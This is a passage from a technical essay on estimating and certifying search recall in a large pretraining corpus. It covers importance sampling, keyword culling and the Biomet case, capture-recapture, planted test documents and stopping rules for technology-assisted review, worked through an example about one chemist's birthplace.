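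The judge finds five supporting documents in the highest-scoring group and none in the others. This gives an estimate of 495 misses and 65% recall. If one labeled document in the lowest-scoring group had also supported the fact, the estimate would have been 90,495 misses and 1% recall.

Now suppose that the lowest-scoring group contains 3,000 supporting documents, most of them indirect mentions. About 97% of the time, the sample will contain none of them, and the estimate for the group will be zero. About 3% of the time, it will contain one, and the estimate will be 90,000. These estimates average out to 3,000, so the method is unbiased, but no single audit can give an estimate near 3,000. If the other two groups hold 495 supporting documents between them, true recall is 20%, but the estimate would usually be around 65%.

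*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports a similar problem in an example from legal search, where recall estimates are much too high on average.

Allocating labels better doesn't solve this, because the best allocation depends on how many supporting documents each group holds, which is what we are trying to estimate. If the lowest-scoring group holds 3,000 supporting documents, the formula assigns it about 74 times as many labels as the highest-scoring group, but if it holds none, the formula assigns it no labels.

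### Giving each document its own chance

*Importance sampling* takes the same idea further by giving each document its own chance of selection. If document x enters the sample with probability p_x and supports the fact, it adds 1/p_x to the estimated total. According to *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025), p_x should be proportional to the square root of the score, if the score accurately predicts which documents match. A document with a score of 0.0001 then has 1/100 the chance of a document with a score of 1. Making p_x proportional to the score itself would lower that to 1/10,000, which samples low-scoring documents too rarely.

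*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) uses importance sampling to choose a score cutoff. The user sets a recall target, a confidence level and a maximum number of labels. The program, SUPG, labels a weighted sample and estimates which cutoff would meet the target. It then lowers the cutoff to allow for chance and returns every document above it, along with any matches from the sample. In the paper's tests, simpler methods without this adjustment missed their targets up to 80% of the time.

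SUPG is designed to meet the recall target even when the scores are poor, but it may then have to return far more documents. Returning the whole collection would always meet the target, but that wouldn't help someone who wants to delete only the pages about Varn's birthplace.

SUPG's guarantee also relies on a normal approximation, which the paper found adequate for samples of more than 100. That finding is less reassuring when only one document in a million supports the fact. Oard and Webber warn that if a sparse sample of the lowest-ranked documents contains no relevant ones, the normal approximation gives that part of the estimate an error of zero.

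*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two methods. It divides items into groups, which protects against misleading scores, and then uses the scores to choose items within each group. It estimates a classifier's error rate, so the ideal sampling weights would select only the items the classifier got wrong. As the paper notes, nobody can know these weights before labeling.

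### What a cheaper certificate has to assume

Scores improve estimates when they separate the documents well, but they can lower the recall that an auditor can certify. In the example with three groups, the auditor labeled 30,000 documents. If we split the 5% risk of error equally among the groups, the search could have missed up to 410,000 documents, so certified recall is 0.2%. A simple random sample of 30,000 with no hits would have certified 0.9%, because 27,000 of the labels would have been in the lowest-scoring group instead of 10,000.

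The lower bound also applies to the lowest-scoring group on its own. Even if the judge read every document outside this group, it would still have to read a random sample of about 26 million documents from the group, and find no supporting documents, to show that at most 100 remained there.

If the auditor assumes that the scores put the groups in the right order, so that supporting documents are no more common in the lowest-scoring group than in the middle one, they could skip the lowest-scoring group. This doesn't help much, because they would have to show that fewer than one in 10 million of the middle group's documents support the fact, which takes over 25 million labels.

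The saving comes from assuming that some part of the pool contains no supporting documents at all.

| Assumption | Unflagged documents left to audit | Labels to certify at most 100 misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 999,990,000 | 29 million |
| The lowest-scoring 900 million contain no support | 99,990,000 | 2.9 million |
| The lowest-scoring 999 million contain no support | 990,000 | 29,000 |

These figures again hold only if no labeled document supports the fact. The last audit is practical, but it assumes that 99.9% of the pool contains no supporting documents. A small sample can't test this assumption, because even if there were a few thousand supporting documents among those 999 million, the sample would almost always contain none of them. The assumption is most likely to fail for indirect mentions, because they are the most likely to have low scores.

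### Counting only the documents that name Varn

The auditor can limit the claim to part of the corpus instead of assuming that the rest contains no support. Suppose that 200,000 documents contain the name "Varn", including all 10,000 flagged documents. An exact search can find all 200,000. If the claim covers only these documents, the unflagged pool shrinks to 190,000, and a clean sample of about 5,600 is enough to certify at most 100 misses.

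A person could label 5,600 documents in about three weeks. This would certify, with 95% confidence, that the search found at least 90% of the supporting documents that name Varn. The certificate covers the post office story and the German sentence, but not the page about the chemist who discovered ostrine, the Russian page that spells the name in Cyrillic, or the scan that reads "Vam".

Suppose 1,000 supporting documents name Varn and 2,000 don't. If the search finds 900 of the 1,000 and none of the 2,000, the certificate is correct, but recall over all supporting documents is only 30%.

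There are good reasons to narrow a search by name. In *To Cull a Mockingbird*, Losey generally warns lawyers against filtering by keyword, but says that names can catch all or almost all of the relevant documents in simple disputes, especially if the names are unusual. "Varn" is an unusual name, and many pages that give a person's birthplace also name the person. A certificate for pages containing the name is useful as long as nobody reports it as "90% recall" without mentioning that restriction.

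The auditor can also widen the list. If 3 million documents contain "Varn", "Lorvik" or "ostrine", certifying at most 100 misses among them takes about 87,000 labels. The wider list includes the ostrine page and any page that misspells Varn's name but spells Lorvik correctly. Each new term increases the number of labels needed in proportion to the number of documents it adds, and the auditor still has to think of the terms.

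Whatever list they choose, auditors should report separately on the documents outside it. If they sampled 3,000 of the 999.8 million documents that don't name Varn and found none relevant, that would limit the misses there to about 998,000. Reporting that limit beside the 90% shows how little the audit establishes about the rest of the corpus.

### Biomet

Lawyers call the same shortcut *keyword culling*. Grossman and Cormack explain that it excludes from review every document that lacks the chosen terms, on the presumption that they are irrelevant. A lawsuit over Biomet hip implants shows how many relevant documents this can miss.

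According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's April 2013 *Order Regarding Discovery of ESI*, Biomet started with 19.5 million documents. Keyword searches reduced these to 3.9 million, and removing duplicates left 2.5 million. Biomet then used technology-assisted review to find the relevant documents among those 2.5 million. The plaintiffs wanted it to go back and apply the review software to all 19.5 million.

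Biomet had sampled the documents that its keywords left out and estimated, with 99% confidence, that between 0.55% and 1.33% of them were relevant. The corresponding range for the original 19.5 million documents was 1.37% to 2.47%. Judge Robert Miller concluded that starting again would turn up only "a comparatively modest number of documents".

Those percentages apply to very large groups, so at the midpoint of each range, the keywords left out about 147,000 of some 374,000 relevant documents. This limited recall to about 61% before the software ranked anything. William Webber's analysis, which Losey cites, put the maximum at 60%. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) warned that the keywords might have excluded more relevant documents than they found.

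Backstop LLP's *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013) calculates that the maximum recall could be anywhere from 22% to 82%. Backstop sold competing review services, but its arithmetic follows from the court's figures. The extremes come from combining opposite ends of the two ranges, so the true figure is probably closer to the middle.

If the software then found 75% of the relevant documents that reached it, an audit of the 2.5 million would give a recall of 75%, but recall over the original collection would be about 46%.

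The judge considered cost as well as the number of missing documents. He estimated that starting again would cost Biomet a million dollars or more, on top of the $1.07 million it had already spent, and found this out of proportion to the likely benefit. He also expected Biomet to consider further search terms, and left the plaintiffs free to pay for the larger search themselves. The plaintiffs had cited a 1985 study of keyword search, apparently Blair and Maron's, but he saw nothing in the record to show that it applied to modern searches.

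Anyone could check the judge's reasoning because relevant documents were common enough to appear in Biomet's sample. Backstop infers that the company labeled about 4,000 of the excluded documents, of which about 1%, or around 40, would have been relevant. But if 2,000 of the 999.8 million documents that don't name Varn support the fact, a sample of 4,000 would have a 99% chance of missing them all.

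## Estimating recall from supporting documents already known

A random sample of a pretraining corpus almost never contains a supporting document, but an auditor may already have some from elsewhere. They can estimate the search's recall by counting how many of these it found. If it found all of 59 supporting documents drawn at random, its recall is at least 95% with 95% confidence, regardless of the corpus's size. By comparison, certifying 90% recall in the Varn example by sampling the unflagged pool took 29 million labels.

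Nobody can draw supporting documents at random without a complete list of them, so auditors who start from known documents have to rely on an assumption other than random sampling.

### An independent reference set

A *reference set* consists of supporting documents that someone gathered without using the search being audited. To build one for Varn, a historian might follow the citations in her biographies, collect pages that link to her encyclopedia entry and write to the Lorvik archive. The auditor then checks which of these documents the corpus contains by searching it for an exact sentence from each, and counts how many of those the audited search flagged.

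In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Nobari use this count to calculate a lower bound on recall. If the search missed k of n reference documents, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for k out of n is an upper limit on the share of all supporting documents it missed. With 10 missed out of 100, recall is at least 83% with 95% confidence. The bound is valid only if the reference documents are independent random draws from all the supporting documents in the corpus.

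Documents that the search itself found can't serve as the reference set, because its recall on them is 100% no matter how many others it missed. Dvořák and colleagues could test their retrained classifiers only on music pages they had already found, so they also consulted experts on the library's collections, who were certain that it didn't hold ten times as much undiscovered music. Their judgment rules out a recall of 5%, but not 50%.

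A reference set from outside the search can still overstate the search's recall. Citations and links mostly lead to pages that name Varn, which are the easiest to find. In the earlier example, the search found 90% of the supporting documents that name her and none of the others, so its recall was 30%. If the historian's 100 pages all name her, the search will have found about 90 of them, giving an estimated recall of about 90%. Adding more pages of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

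Gathering documents by several routes reduces this bias. In *The optimal approach for retrieving systematic reviews*, Heinen, Goossen and colleagues (2024) got the best results by searching two medical databases and also checking reference lists. The auditor should report recall separately for each kind of document. For example, "found 90 of 95 pages that name Varn, and 0 of 5 that don't" is much more informative than "found 90 of 100".

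With a good reference set, the auditor can also measure what each tool adds. Suppose word matching catches 70 of 100 reference documents, embedding search catches 15 of the remaining 30, and entity search catches 5 of the last 15. The combined miss rate is the product of the three separate ones:

30/100 × 15/30 × 10/15 = 10%.

The figure for entity search depends on only 15 documents, so it is very uncertain. Anthony and Nobari therefore recommend using the breakdown to diagnose the search and the combined count to certify recall.

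### Estimating the total from the overlap between two searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If 80% of the second batch have marks, the first batch probably contained about 80% of the fish. This method is called *capture-recapture*. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen's 1896 study of fish in a Danish fjord and explains how to apply it to any search by two people or tools.

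Suppose tool A finds 600 supporting documents and tool B finds 500, with 400 in both lists. Tool A found 400 of B's 500 documents, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all supporting documents, the total is 600 / 0.8 = 750.

In general, let N_A and N_B be the numbers that the two tools find, and N_AB the number that both find. The tools find a given document with probabilities of about N_A / N and N_B / N. If they are independent, the probability that both find it is the product of the two, so

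N_AB / N ≈ (N_A / N) × (N_B / N), and therefore N ≈ N_A × N_B / N_AB.

Here N is 600 × 500 / 400 = 750. Together the tools found 600 + 500 − 400 = 700 different documents, so they missed an estimated 50 and their estimated combined recall is 93%.

Now suppose the tools actually missed 350 documents, all indirect mentions that neither tool could recognize. The true total is 1,050 and recall is 67%, but the two lists are the same as before. The margin of error doesn't reveal the problem either. A formula from Webster and Kemp puts the standard deviation of the number missed at about 10, so 350 misses would seem practically impossible.

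Recall can be overestimated even when tools A and B don't share a complete blind spot. Suppose there are 500 easy documents, which each tool finds with probability 90%, and 500 hard ones, which each finds with probability 10%, independently for each document. On average, each tool finds 500 documents, and 410 are on both lists. Together they find 590 of the 1,000 documents, a recall of 59%, but the estimated total is about 610, which implies a recall of 97%. The estimated total is too low because a document found by A is more likely to be an easy one, and so more likely to be found by B as well.

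Catch rates can differ even more than this in practice. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) tests how well text matching finds where parts of a large computer-checked proof are used. A simple matcher found 97.3% of uses in the same file but only 16.1% of uses in other files.

That paper also measures an error in the other direction. False matches inflate the estimated total, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. If B's list contained another 500 documents that were irrelevant, N_B would be 1,000 and the estimated total would double to 1,500. A judge therefore has to check both lists before anyone compares them.

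### Tests in systematic reviews

Medical researchers have used capture-recapture to check systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, looked for clinical trials in ten years of the journal *Diabetic Medicine*. They searched the Medline database and went through the journal by hand. One search found 150 articles and the other found 123, with 115 in common. They estimated that there were 2 more articles that neither search had found, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 6. This was a favorable case, because a person who goes through every issue has some chance of noticing any relevant article.

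In a review that Webster and Kemp describe, two authors found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common. The formula estimates that about four relevant papers were missed by both. But both authors chose from the same set of roughly 8,000 papers, so the estimate doesn't cover relevant papers outside that set.

Larger searches have produced lower estimates of recall. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule when searching* (Kastner, Straus and colleagues, 2009) compared results from four databases. At the first stage of screening, the searches had found 1,246 of an estimated 1,838 potentially relevant articles, or 68%. At the final stage, they had found 42 of an estimated 49, or 86%.

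The choice of model can also change the estimate. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes work by Rücker and colleagues, who applied two models to the same search results. The models estimated 82 and 127 missing articles for one review, and 140 and 188 for another. No one knew the true total for any of these reviews, so we can't tell from them which estimates were right.

Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, knew the true number of relevant documents because they used 94 collections in which people had already labeled every document. The collections typically held several thousand documents, of which 1% to 7% were relevant. In place of several human searchers, the study used four kinds of classifier and one program that picked documents at random. Each of the five kept its own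 list of the relevant documents it found.

They then estimated the number of missed documents from f₁, the number on exactly one list, and f₂, the number on exactly two:

missed ≈ f₁² / (2 f₂).

If many documents are on only one list, many more are probably on none. In one run, the searchers found 92 relevant documents, with 40 on one list and 33 on two. The formula gives 24 missed documents, for an estimated total of 116. The true total was 120.

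That run was better than most. Bron and colleagues repeated the test 30 times on each collection and recorded the true recall when estimated recall first reached 95%. True recall averaged 84% and was 95% or more in only 10% of the runs. When they used the upper end of the confidence interval for the total instead, true recall averaged 96% but was still below 95% in 30% of the runs. Part of the shortfall probably comes from checking the estimate after every ten documents, since one estimate of the total that was too low by chance could end the run. The formula also gives only a lower bound on the total when some documents are harder to find than others.

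These tests were easier than a search of a pretraining corpus. The random program supplied about a fifth of the documents, so even a document that every classifier ranked last had some chance of turning up. Among a billion documents, the random program would find almost no supporting documents. The lists would then come only from the classifiers, which all used the same kind of word counts and could easily miss the same indirect mentions.

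### Models that allow for dependence

Statisticians measure the dependence between two searches with an *odds ratio*:

(found by both × found by neither) / (found only by A × found only by B).

The odds ratio is 1 if the searches are independent and above 1 if they tend to find the same documents. In the example with 350 missed documents, it is (400 × 350) / (200 × 100) = 7. Two searches alone don't provide enough data to calculate it, because the number of documents found by neither is unknown.

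A third search gives some information about whether tools A and B tend to find the same documents. Suppose tool C finds 500 supporting documents. Both A and B found 300 of these, only A found 100, only B found 40, and neither found the other 60. All four counts are known for C's documents, so we can calculate the odds ratio between A and B, which is (300 × 60) / (100 × 40) = 4.5.

A standard *log-linear model* assumes that the odds ratio is the same among the documents C didn't find. Of those documents, 100 were found by both A and B, 100 by A alone, 60 by B alone, and an unknown number u by neither. Setting (100 × u) / (100 × 60) equal to 4.5 gives u = 270. The estimated total is then 760 + 270 = 1,030, which lowers the estimated combined recall of A and B from 93% to 68%.

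If the auditor instead used C's list as a reference set, they would see that A and B had found 440 of its 500 documents, or 88%. The same three lists therefore give recall estimates of 68%, 88% and 93%. If there are another 1,000 supporting documents that none of the three tools can find, the lists stay the same and all three estimates are too high.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains that every estimate needs an assumption about how the documents on no list relate to those on at least one, and that this assumption can't be tested from the data. Two models can fit the lists equally well and give arbitrarily different totals.

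Another approach is to assume independence only among similar documents. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this idea for cases where the relevant features have been measured. In the example with easy and hard documents, the method gives the correct totals if we know which documents are easy and which are hard. The tools share 405 of the 450 easy documents that each finds, which gives a total of 500. They share 5 of the 50 hard documents that each finds, which also gives 500. But the second estimate depends on an overlap of five documents. If the overlap had been three by chance, the estimate would have been 833.

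Features such as language, length and whether a page names Varn are easy to record, but grouping documents by them helps only if each tool finds some documents in every group. If neither tool finds any page that omits her name, there is no overlap from which to estimate how many such pages exist. According to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), grouping by features and log-linear models are the two main approaches to dependence, and standard log-linear models can't handle differences in how easy individual items are to find.

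*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) calculates a range of totals from a range of odds ratios that the researcher considers plausible, rather than from a single value for the dependence. For tools A and B, the number of missed documents is 50 times the odds ratio. If the odds ratio is between 1 and 7, the tools missed between 50 and 350 documents, and recall is between 67% and 93%, before allowing for chance. The researcher still has to justify the upper limit of 7.

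Researchers disagree about what to do when no assumption seems safe. Webster and Kemp consider a lower bound on the number of missed items better than no estimate, although they warn that the method fails badly if one group is much harder to find. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues say that researchers shouldn't publish any estimate in such cases. For removing a fact, a low estimate of recall is more useful than a high one. Tools that miss the same pages make recall look better than it is, so an estimate of 93% may not mean the search was good, but an estimate of 50% is good evidence that it needs more work.

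The recall estimate can also be too low if the tools specialize in different documents. If A searches mainly English pages and B mainly German ones, they will share few documents even if together they have found nearly all the supporting ones. Spoor and colleagues note that this kind of negative dependence makes the estimated total too high.

### Planted and rewritten documents

An auditor can write hard documents instead of looking for them. They take a page known to give Varn's birthplace, rewrite it to call her only "the chemist who discovered ostrine", add it to a test copy of the corpus and run the search. If they make 59 such pages, each from a different randomly chosen original, and the search catches all of them, the zero-count formula gives a catch rate of at least 95% for this kind of text, with 95% confidence.

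Anthony and Nobari call a more general version of this test a *stress-test certificate*. It works as follows:

1. The auditor fixes the search and a method for producing variants, such as a particular paraphrasing model or a program that imitates text-recognition errors.
2. They draw supporting documents at random and produce a set of variants of each one.
3. They count the documents for which at least one variant escapes the search. The Clopper–Pearson formula turns this count into an upper limit on how often that happens.
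4. They also pick one variant of each document at random and count how many of these escape. The same formula then limits the average share of variants that escape.

These two limits can be very different. If every document has five variants and exactly one of them escapes, the first rate is 100% and the second is 20%. The first rate helps find weaknesses in the search, but the second is closer to a recall figure because it describes a typical variant rather than the hardest one in each set. If the auditor wants both limits to hold together with 95% confidence and splits the risk of error equally between them, the number of successes needed rises from 59 to 72.

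The certificate applies only to variants that the declared method produces. Anthony and Nobari stress that it doesn't guarantee that the search recognizes meaning in general. A test with English paraphrases provides no evidence about Russian translations or scans that read "Vam", although the auditor could declare and test those as separate methods.

The certificate describes variants of supporting documents in general only if the originals are a random sample of all supporting documents, just as with a reference set. If the auditor draws the originals from the 900 documents that the search found, the certificate covers only rewritten versions of those 900. This is still useful, because the rewriting can remove the words that made the originals easy to find.

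Rewritten pages may also be easier to find than real ones. A language model asked to describe Varn without naming her might write a short page that states her birthplace in the first sentence, while a real page might mention it once in a 3,000-word history of the post office. The auditor can make the test harder by inserting the rewritten sentence into long, unrelated pages. They should also use different language models to write the test pages and to train the search classifier, because the classifier may have learned to recognize the style of the model used to train it.

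A judge should check each rewritten page before the search runs, since a paraphrase that drops "Lorvik" no longer supports the fact. If the judge checks only the pages the search misses, they may be tempted to explain the misses away.

Even with exact catch rates, the auditor can't calculate overall recall without knowing how common each kind of document is. Suppose the search catches 99% of plain statements and 20% of descriptions. If the corpus contains 1,000 plain statements and 100 descriptions, recall is 92%, but with 2,000 descriptions it would be 46%.

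### What replaces the random sample

| Design | What the auditor has to assume | How it could fail for Varn |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | The reference documents are like a random sample of all supporting documents | The historian's pages all name her |
| Two overlapping searches | Finding a document with one tool doesn't make it more or less likely that the other finds it | Both tools miss the ostrine page |
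| Three searches with a log-linear model | The dependence between two tools is the same whether or not the third finds the document | All three tools rely on her name |
| Rewritten documents | Real documents are as easy to find as the rewritten ones, and the declared kinds cover everything that matters | Nobody thinks to test misspelled scans |

The auditor can use one design to check another, for example by planting 100 descriptions that don't name Varn and running tools A and B on them. If both tools find the same 20 and no others, they clearly aren't independent for this kind of page, and the auditor shouldn't use their overlap to estimate how many such pages the tools missed. If neither tool finds any, the 93% recall estimate can apply only to pages that name her.

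## When a search may stop

Supporting documents turn up less and less often as a technology-assisted review continues, but the review has no natural end, so searchers need a stopping rule. Under some rules, they stop once recall has probably reached a goal, such as 80%. Under others, they stop when further reading is unproductive or wouldn't change a decision. A search can become unproductive while recall is still low, for example if it has found every supporting page that names Ilse Varn but missed all the ones that don't name her.

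*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024) argues that researchers who stop screening early should state how confident they are of having reached a given recall. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) found 96 reviews in which software excluded records that nobody had read, and 57 of them didn't even report their stopping rule.

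### Stopping at the first good estimate

Reviewers often label a random sample of the collection before the search begins. They estimate the search's recall as the share of the sample's relevant documents that it has found so far. They check this estimate after every batch and stop when it first reaches the goal.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, use a simple example to show that this falls short on average. Suppose all N documents in a collection are relevant and the goal is 50% recall. The reviewers draw n of the documents at random and stop when they have come across half of these. On average, the n documents divide the reading order into n + 1 equal gaps, so average recall at the stopping point is

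(1/2) · n/(n + 1) · (N + 1)/N.

This is below 1/2 unless the sample includes the whole collection. With 10 sampled documents and a large collection, it is 45.5%.

A larger sample nearly removes this bias, but any single search is still likely to miss the goal. With a goal of 80% and 10 relevant documents in the sample, the reviewers stop when they find the eighth. Average recall is then 73%, and 68% of searches stop too early. With 100 relevant documents in the sample, average recall rises to 79%, but 56% of searches still stop too early. Lewis and colleagues describe a small correction in which the reviewers wait for at most one more sampled document. With 10 relevant documents in the sample, they stop at the ninth, which raises average recall to 82%, but 38% of searches still stop too early.

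Some reviewers estimate the number of relevant documents from an initial sample and stop when they have found the required share of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculate the results for a collection of 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, with a sample of 1,000 and a recall goal of 95%. The reviewers stop too early 48% of the time. Another 29% of the time, the estimate is so high that they read the whole collection without reaching the required number. The method saves work and meets the goal only 23% of the time.

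### Repeating an elusion test until it passes

Lewis and colleagues point out that repeated elusion tests have the same bias. Reviewers run a test when they think they have finished, and stop if the sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they use the sample to train the classifier, continue the review and test again later. Each new test is another chance to draw a sample that happens to miss the relevant documents that remain.

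If elusion is 1%, a sample of 299 documents contains nothing relevant about 5% of the time. If reviewers ran ten such tests and elusion stayed at 1%, they would have a 40% chance of drawing at least one sample with nothing relevant, even if they used fresh documents each time. Elusion normally falls as a review continues, which makes the risk smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* recommends *error spending* as one solution. The auditor divides the accepted risk of error among the tests before seeing any labels, for example 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous test's risk for each later one. The total can never exceed 5%, however many tests there are. To certify that elusion is at most 1%, the first three tests would need clean samples of 368, 437 and 505 documents, so each test needs only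 about 70 more labels than the one before. Another solution is a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that hold simultaneously at every sample size, so the auditor can check after each label.

Lewis and colleagues note that courts have penalized parties for missing a stated goal, and cite a 2018 antitrust case about airline travel.

### Waiting for hidden documents

Lewis and colleagues propose a rule that avoids repeated tests. It works as follows:

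1. Before the search, reviewers label random documents from the collection until they have r relevant ones.
2. They hide this list from the people and software doing the search.
3. The search proceeds in any way and in any order, and the reviewers count how many of the hidden documents it has reached.
4. The search stops when it reaches the j-th hidden document, where j is a number fixed in advance.

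To choose j, imagine a mark in the reading order at the point where recall reaches the goal g. Each hidden document is a random relevant document, so it comes before the mark with probability g. The number of hidden documents before the mark therefore follows a binomial distribution. The search stops too early only if at least j of them come before the mark. To keep this risk no higher than δ, the reviewers choose the smallest j for which

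Σ C(r, k) · g^k · (1 − g)^(r − k) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = j − 1, and C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from r. Statisticians call a point such as the mark a *quantile*, so this is a quantile rule. The reviewers can check their count as often as they like, because j is fixed and only one point in the reading order can end the search.

If the search has to find every hidden document, the condition becomes g^r ≤ δ. For 80% recall, 95% confidence requires at least 14 hidden documents, because 0.8^13 is 5.5% and 0.8^14 is 4.4%. With more hidden documents, the search can stop before finding them all. The table uses Lewis and colleagues' values for 80% recall at 95% confidence. The last column is j/(r + 1), the average recall when the search stops.

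| Hidden documents (r) | Stop when this many are found (j) | Average recall at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 22 | 21 | 91% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Every row gives the same guarantee. Hiding more documents lets the search stop closer to 80%, which can save a lot of reading because the last relevant documents are usually far apart in the ranking.

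Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman had earlier proposed the *target rule*, which hides 10 relevant documents and stops when the search has found all of them. They calculated that this gives at least 70% recall with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues show that it is the quantile rule with r = j = 10, and that it certifies slightly more than 74% recall at the same confidence. Nine documents would be enough for 70%. They also warn that a single labeling error can greatly prolong a search that has to find every hidden document. If a reviewer wrongly labeled one of the hidden documents as relevant, it may be near the bottom of the ranking, and the search will continue until it gets there.

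Lewis and colleagues measured how sample size affects the amount of reading by simulating searches for nine categories of news article in a collection of about 160,000 articles. They drew 100 random samples of each size and counted all the reading, including that needed to find the hidden documents. For one category of medium difficulty, the worst search with 14 hidden documents required 14 times as much reading as the worst with 30. For a harder category, the worst search with 14 hidden documents required reading nearly the whole collection, and the worst case required the least reading with 129 hidden documents.

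Adding a few hidden documents can increase the effort a search takes. With 21, the search still has to find all of them, and in most categories this took more effort than using 14. With 22, it can leave one unfound, and the effort fell.

Articles about Algeria were an exception. They made up only 0.24% of the collection, so finding each hidden document meant labeling about 410 irrelevant ones. The category was also easy to classify, and the search reached every relevant article within the first 6,400 documents. Stopping earlier could save very little reading, so using 14 hidden documents required the least labeling overall.

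### Reading at random until low recall is implausible

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule doesn't need hidden documents. The reviewers follow the classifier's ranking until they think they have found enough, then read the remaining documents in random order. After each one, they calculate how unlikely their results would be if recall were still below the goal.

Suppose they found a relevant documents by following the ranking and left N unread. They have since read n of these at random and found k more relevant ones. If recall is still below the goal g, the N documents must have included at least

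K = ⌊(a + k)/g − a + 1⌋

relevant ones, where the brackets mean rounding down. The reviewers then use the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the probability that a random n of the N documents would include k or fewer of these K. If it is below 5%, they stop.

This rule requires more reading when the classifier is poor or relevant documents are rare, but a poor classifier doesn't make it less reliable. One test collection had 5,999 documents, of which 47 were relevant. When a simulated review had found 45 of them, recall was above 95%, but stopping still required ruling out three or more relevant documents among the 5,029 unread. That takes a random sample of about 3,200 documents, even if none of them is relevant. In another collection, stopping required ruling out 13 or more among 3,369, which takes a sample of only about 700.

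Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also tested a version that doesn't require reviewers to read documents at random. It treats the most recently read documents as if they were a random sample of those remaining when that stretch of reading began, and tries every possible starting point. This is conservative if the documents the classifier chose are at least as likely to be relevant as the ones it left behind.

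Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated reviews with a goal of 95% recall and 95% confidence. The random version missed the goal in 3.29% of cases and saved 15% of the reading, while the version without random reading missed it in 0.95% and saved 17%. Both versions repeat the test after every document, which Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge they didn't formally account for. In a separate simulation of the random version, with a million samples, the error rate stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 5%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the bias from repeated testing is small in practice.

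### Rules without a random sample

Random samples require a lot of reading, so many reviewers use rules of thumb, such as stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's tests, this rule saved 41% of the reading on average but missed the 95% recall goal in 39% of cases. It would also work badly for Varn's birthplace, because only 9% of the flagged documents support the fact. If the judge read the 10,000 flagged documents in random order, the rule would stop the search after about 1,230 documents on average. By then the judge would have found only about 110 of the 900 supporting documents.

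The *knee rule*, also by Cormack and Grossman, uses a graph of relevant documents found against documents read. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens, and the bend is called the knee. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, give the formula. If the knee comes after i documents and the reviewers have now read s, the ratio of the two slopes is

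[R(i) / i] · [(s − i) / (R(s) − R(i) + 1)],

where R(i) is the number of relevant documents among the first i. The reviewers stop when this ratio reaches 6, or a higher value if they have found fewer than 150 relevant documents.

Suppose the first 2,000 documents in the search for Varn contain 850 that support the fact, and the next 2,000 contain 20. The ratio is about 40, so the search stops. The formula doesn't include the number of unread documents, so the result is the same whether 4,000 remain or a billion.

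Yang and colleagues propose a stopping rule called Quant, which estimates recall from the classifier's probabilities. If p_i is the probability that document i is relevant, the estimated recall is the sum of p_i over the documents already read, divided by the sum over the whole collection. Quant stops the search when this estimate reaches the recall goal. A more cautious version, QuantCI, stops only when the lower end of an approximate 95% confidence interval reaches the goal.

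Both depend on accurate probabilities. Yang and colleagues found that the estimated number of unread relevant documents was usually too high in easy categories, where many documents looked relevant, and too low in hard ones. In a pretraining corpus, tiny errors in the probabilities would greatly change the recall estimate. If the classifier gave the billion unflagged documents an average probability of 1 in 10 million, Quant would estimate about 100 misses and 90% recall. With an average of 1 in a million, it would estimate 1,000 misses and 47% recall. Checking which average is right would take a random sample of millions of documents.

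Another approach treats relevant documents as random events that become less frequent further down the ranking. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam fit a curve to the rate at which relevant documents have appeared so far, then extend it to predict how many remain (*Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, 2023). They compared four curve shapes and two statistical models, the Poisson process and the Cox process. In most cases, their method reached the desired recall without excessive reading. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson later added information from a text classifier (*Combining counting processes and classification improves a stopping rule*, 2023). The prediction still assumes that the curve continues in the same way through the unread documents.

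*Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of stopping methods. It simulates 223 reviews of 81 collections and tests 15 methods with many different settings. The table shows six of the methods that aim for a chosen recall.

| Stopping rule | Runs that missed an 80% goal | Runs that missed a 95% goal | Average recall with a 95% goal |
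|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric rule | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Quantile rule | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| QuantCI | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Estimate from an initial random sample | 45% | 51% | 89% |
| Poisson process | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| Quant | 91% | 91% | 24% |

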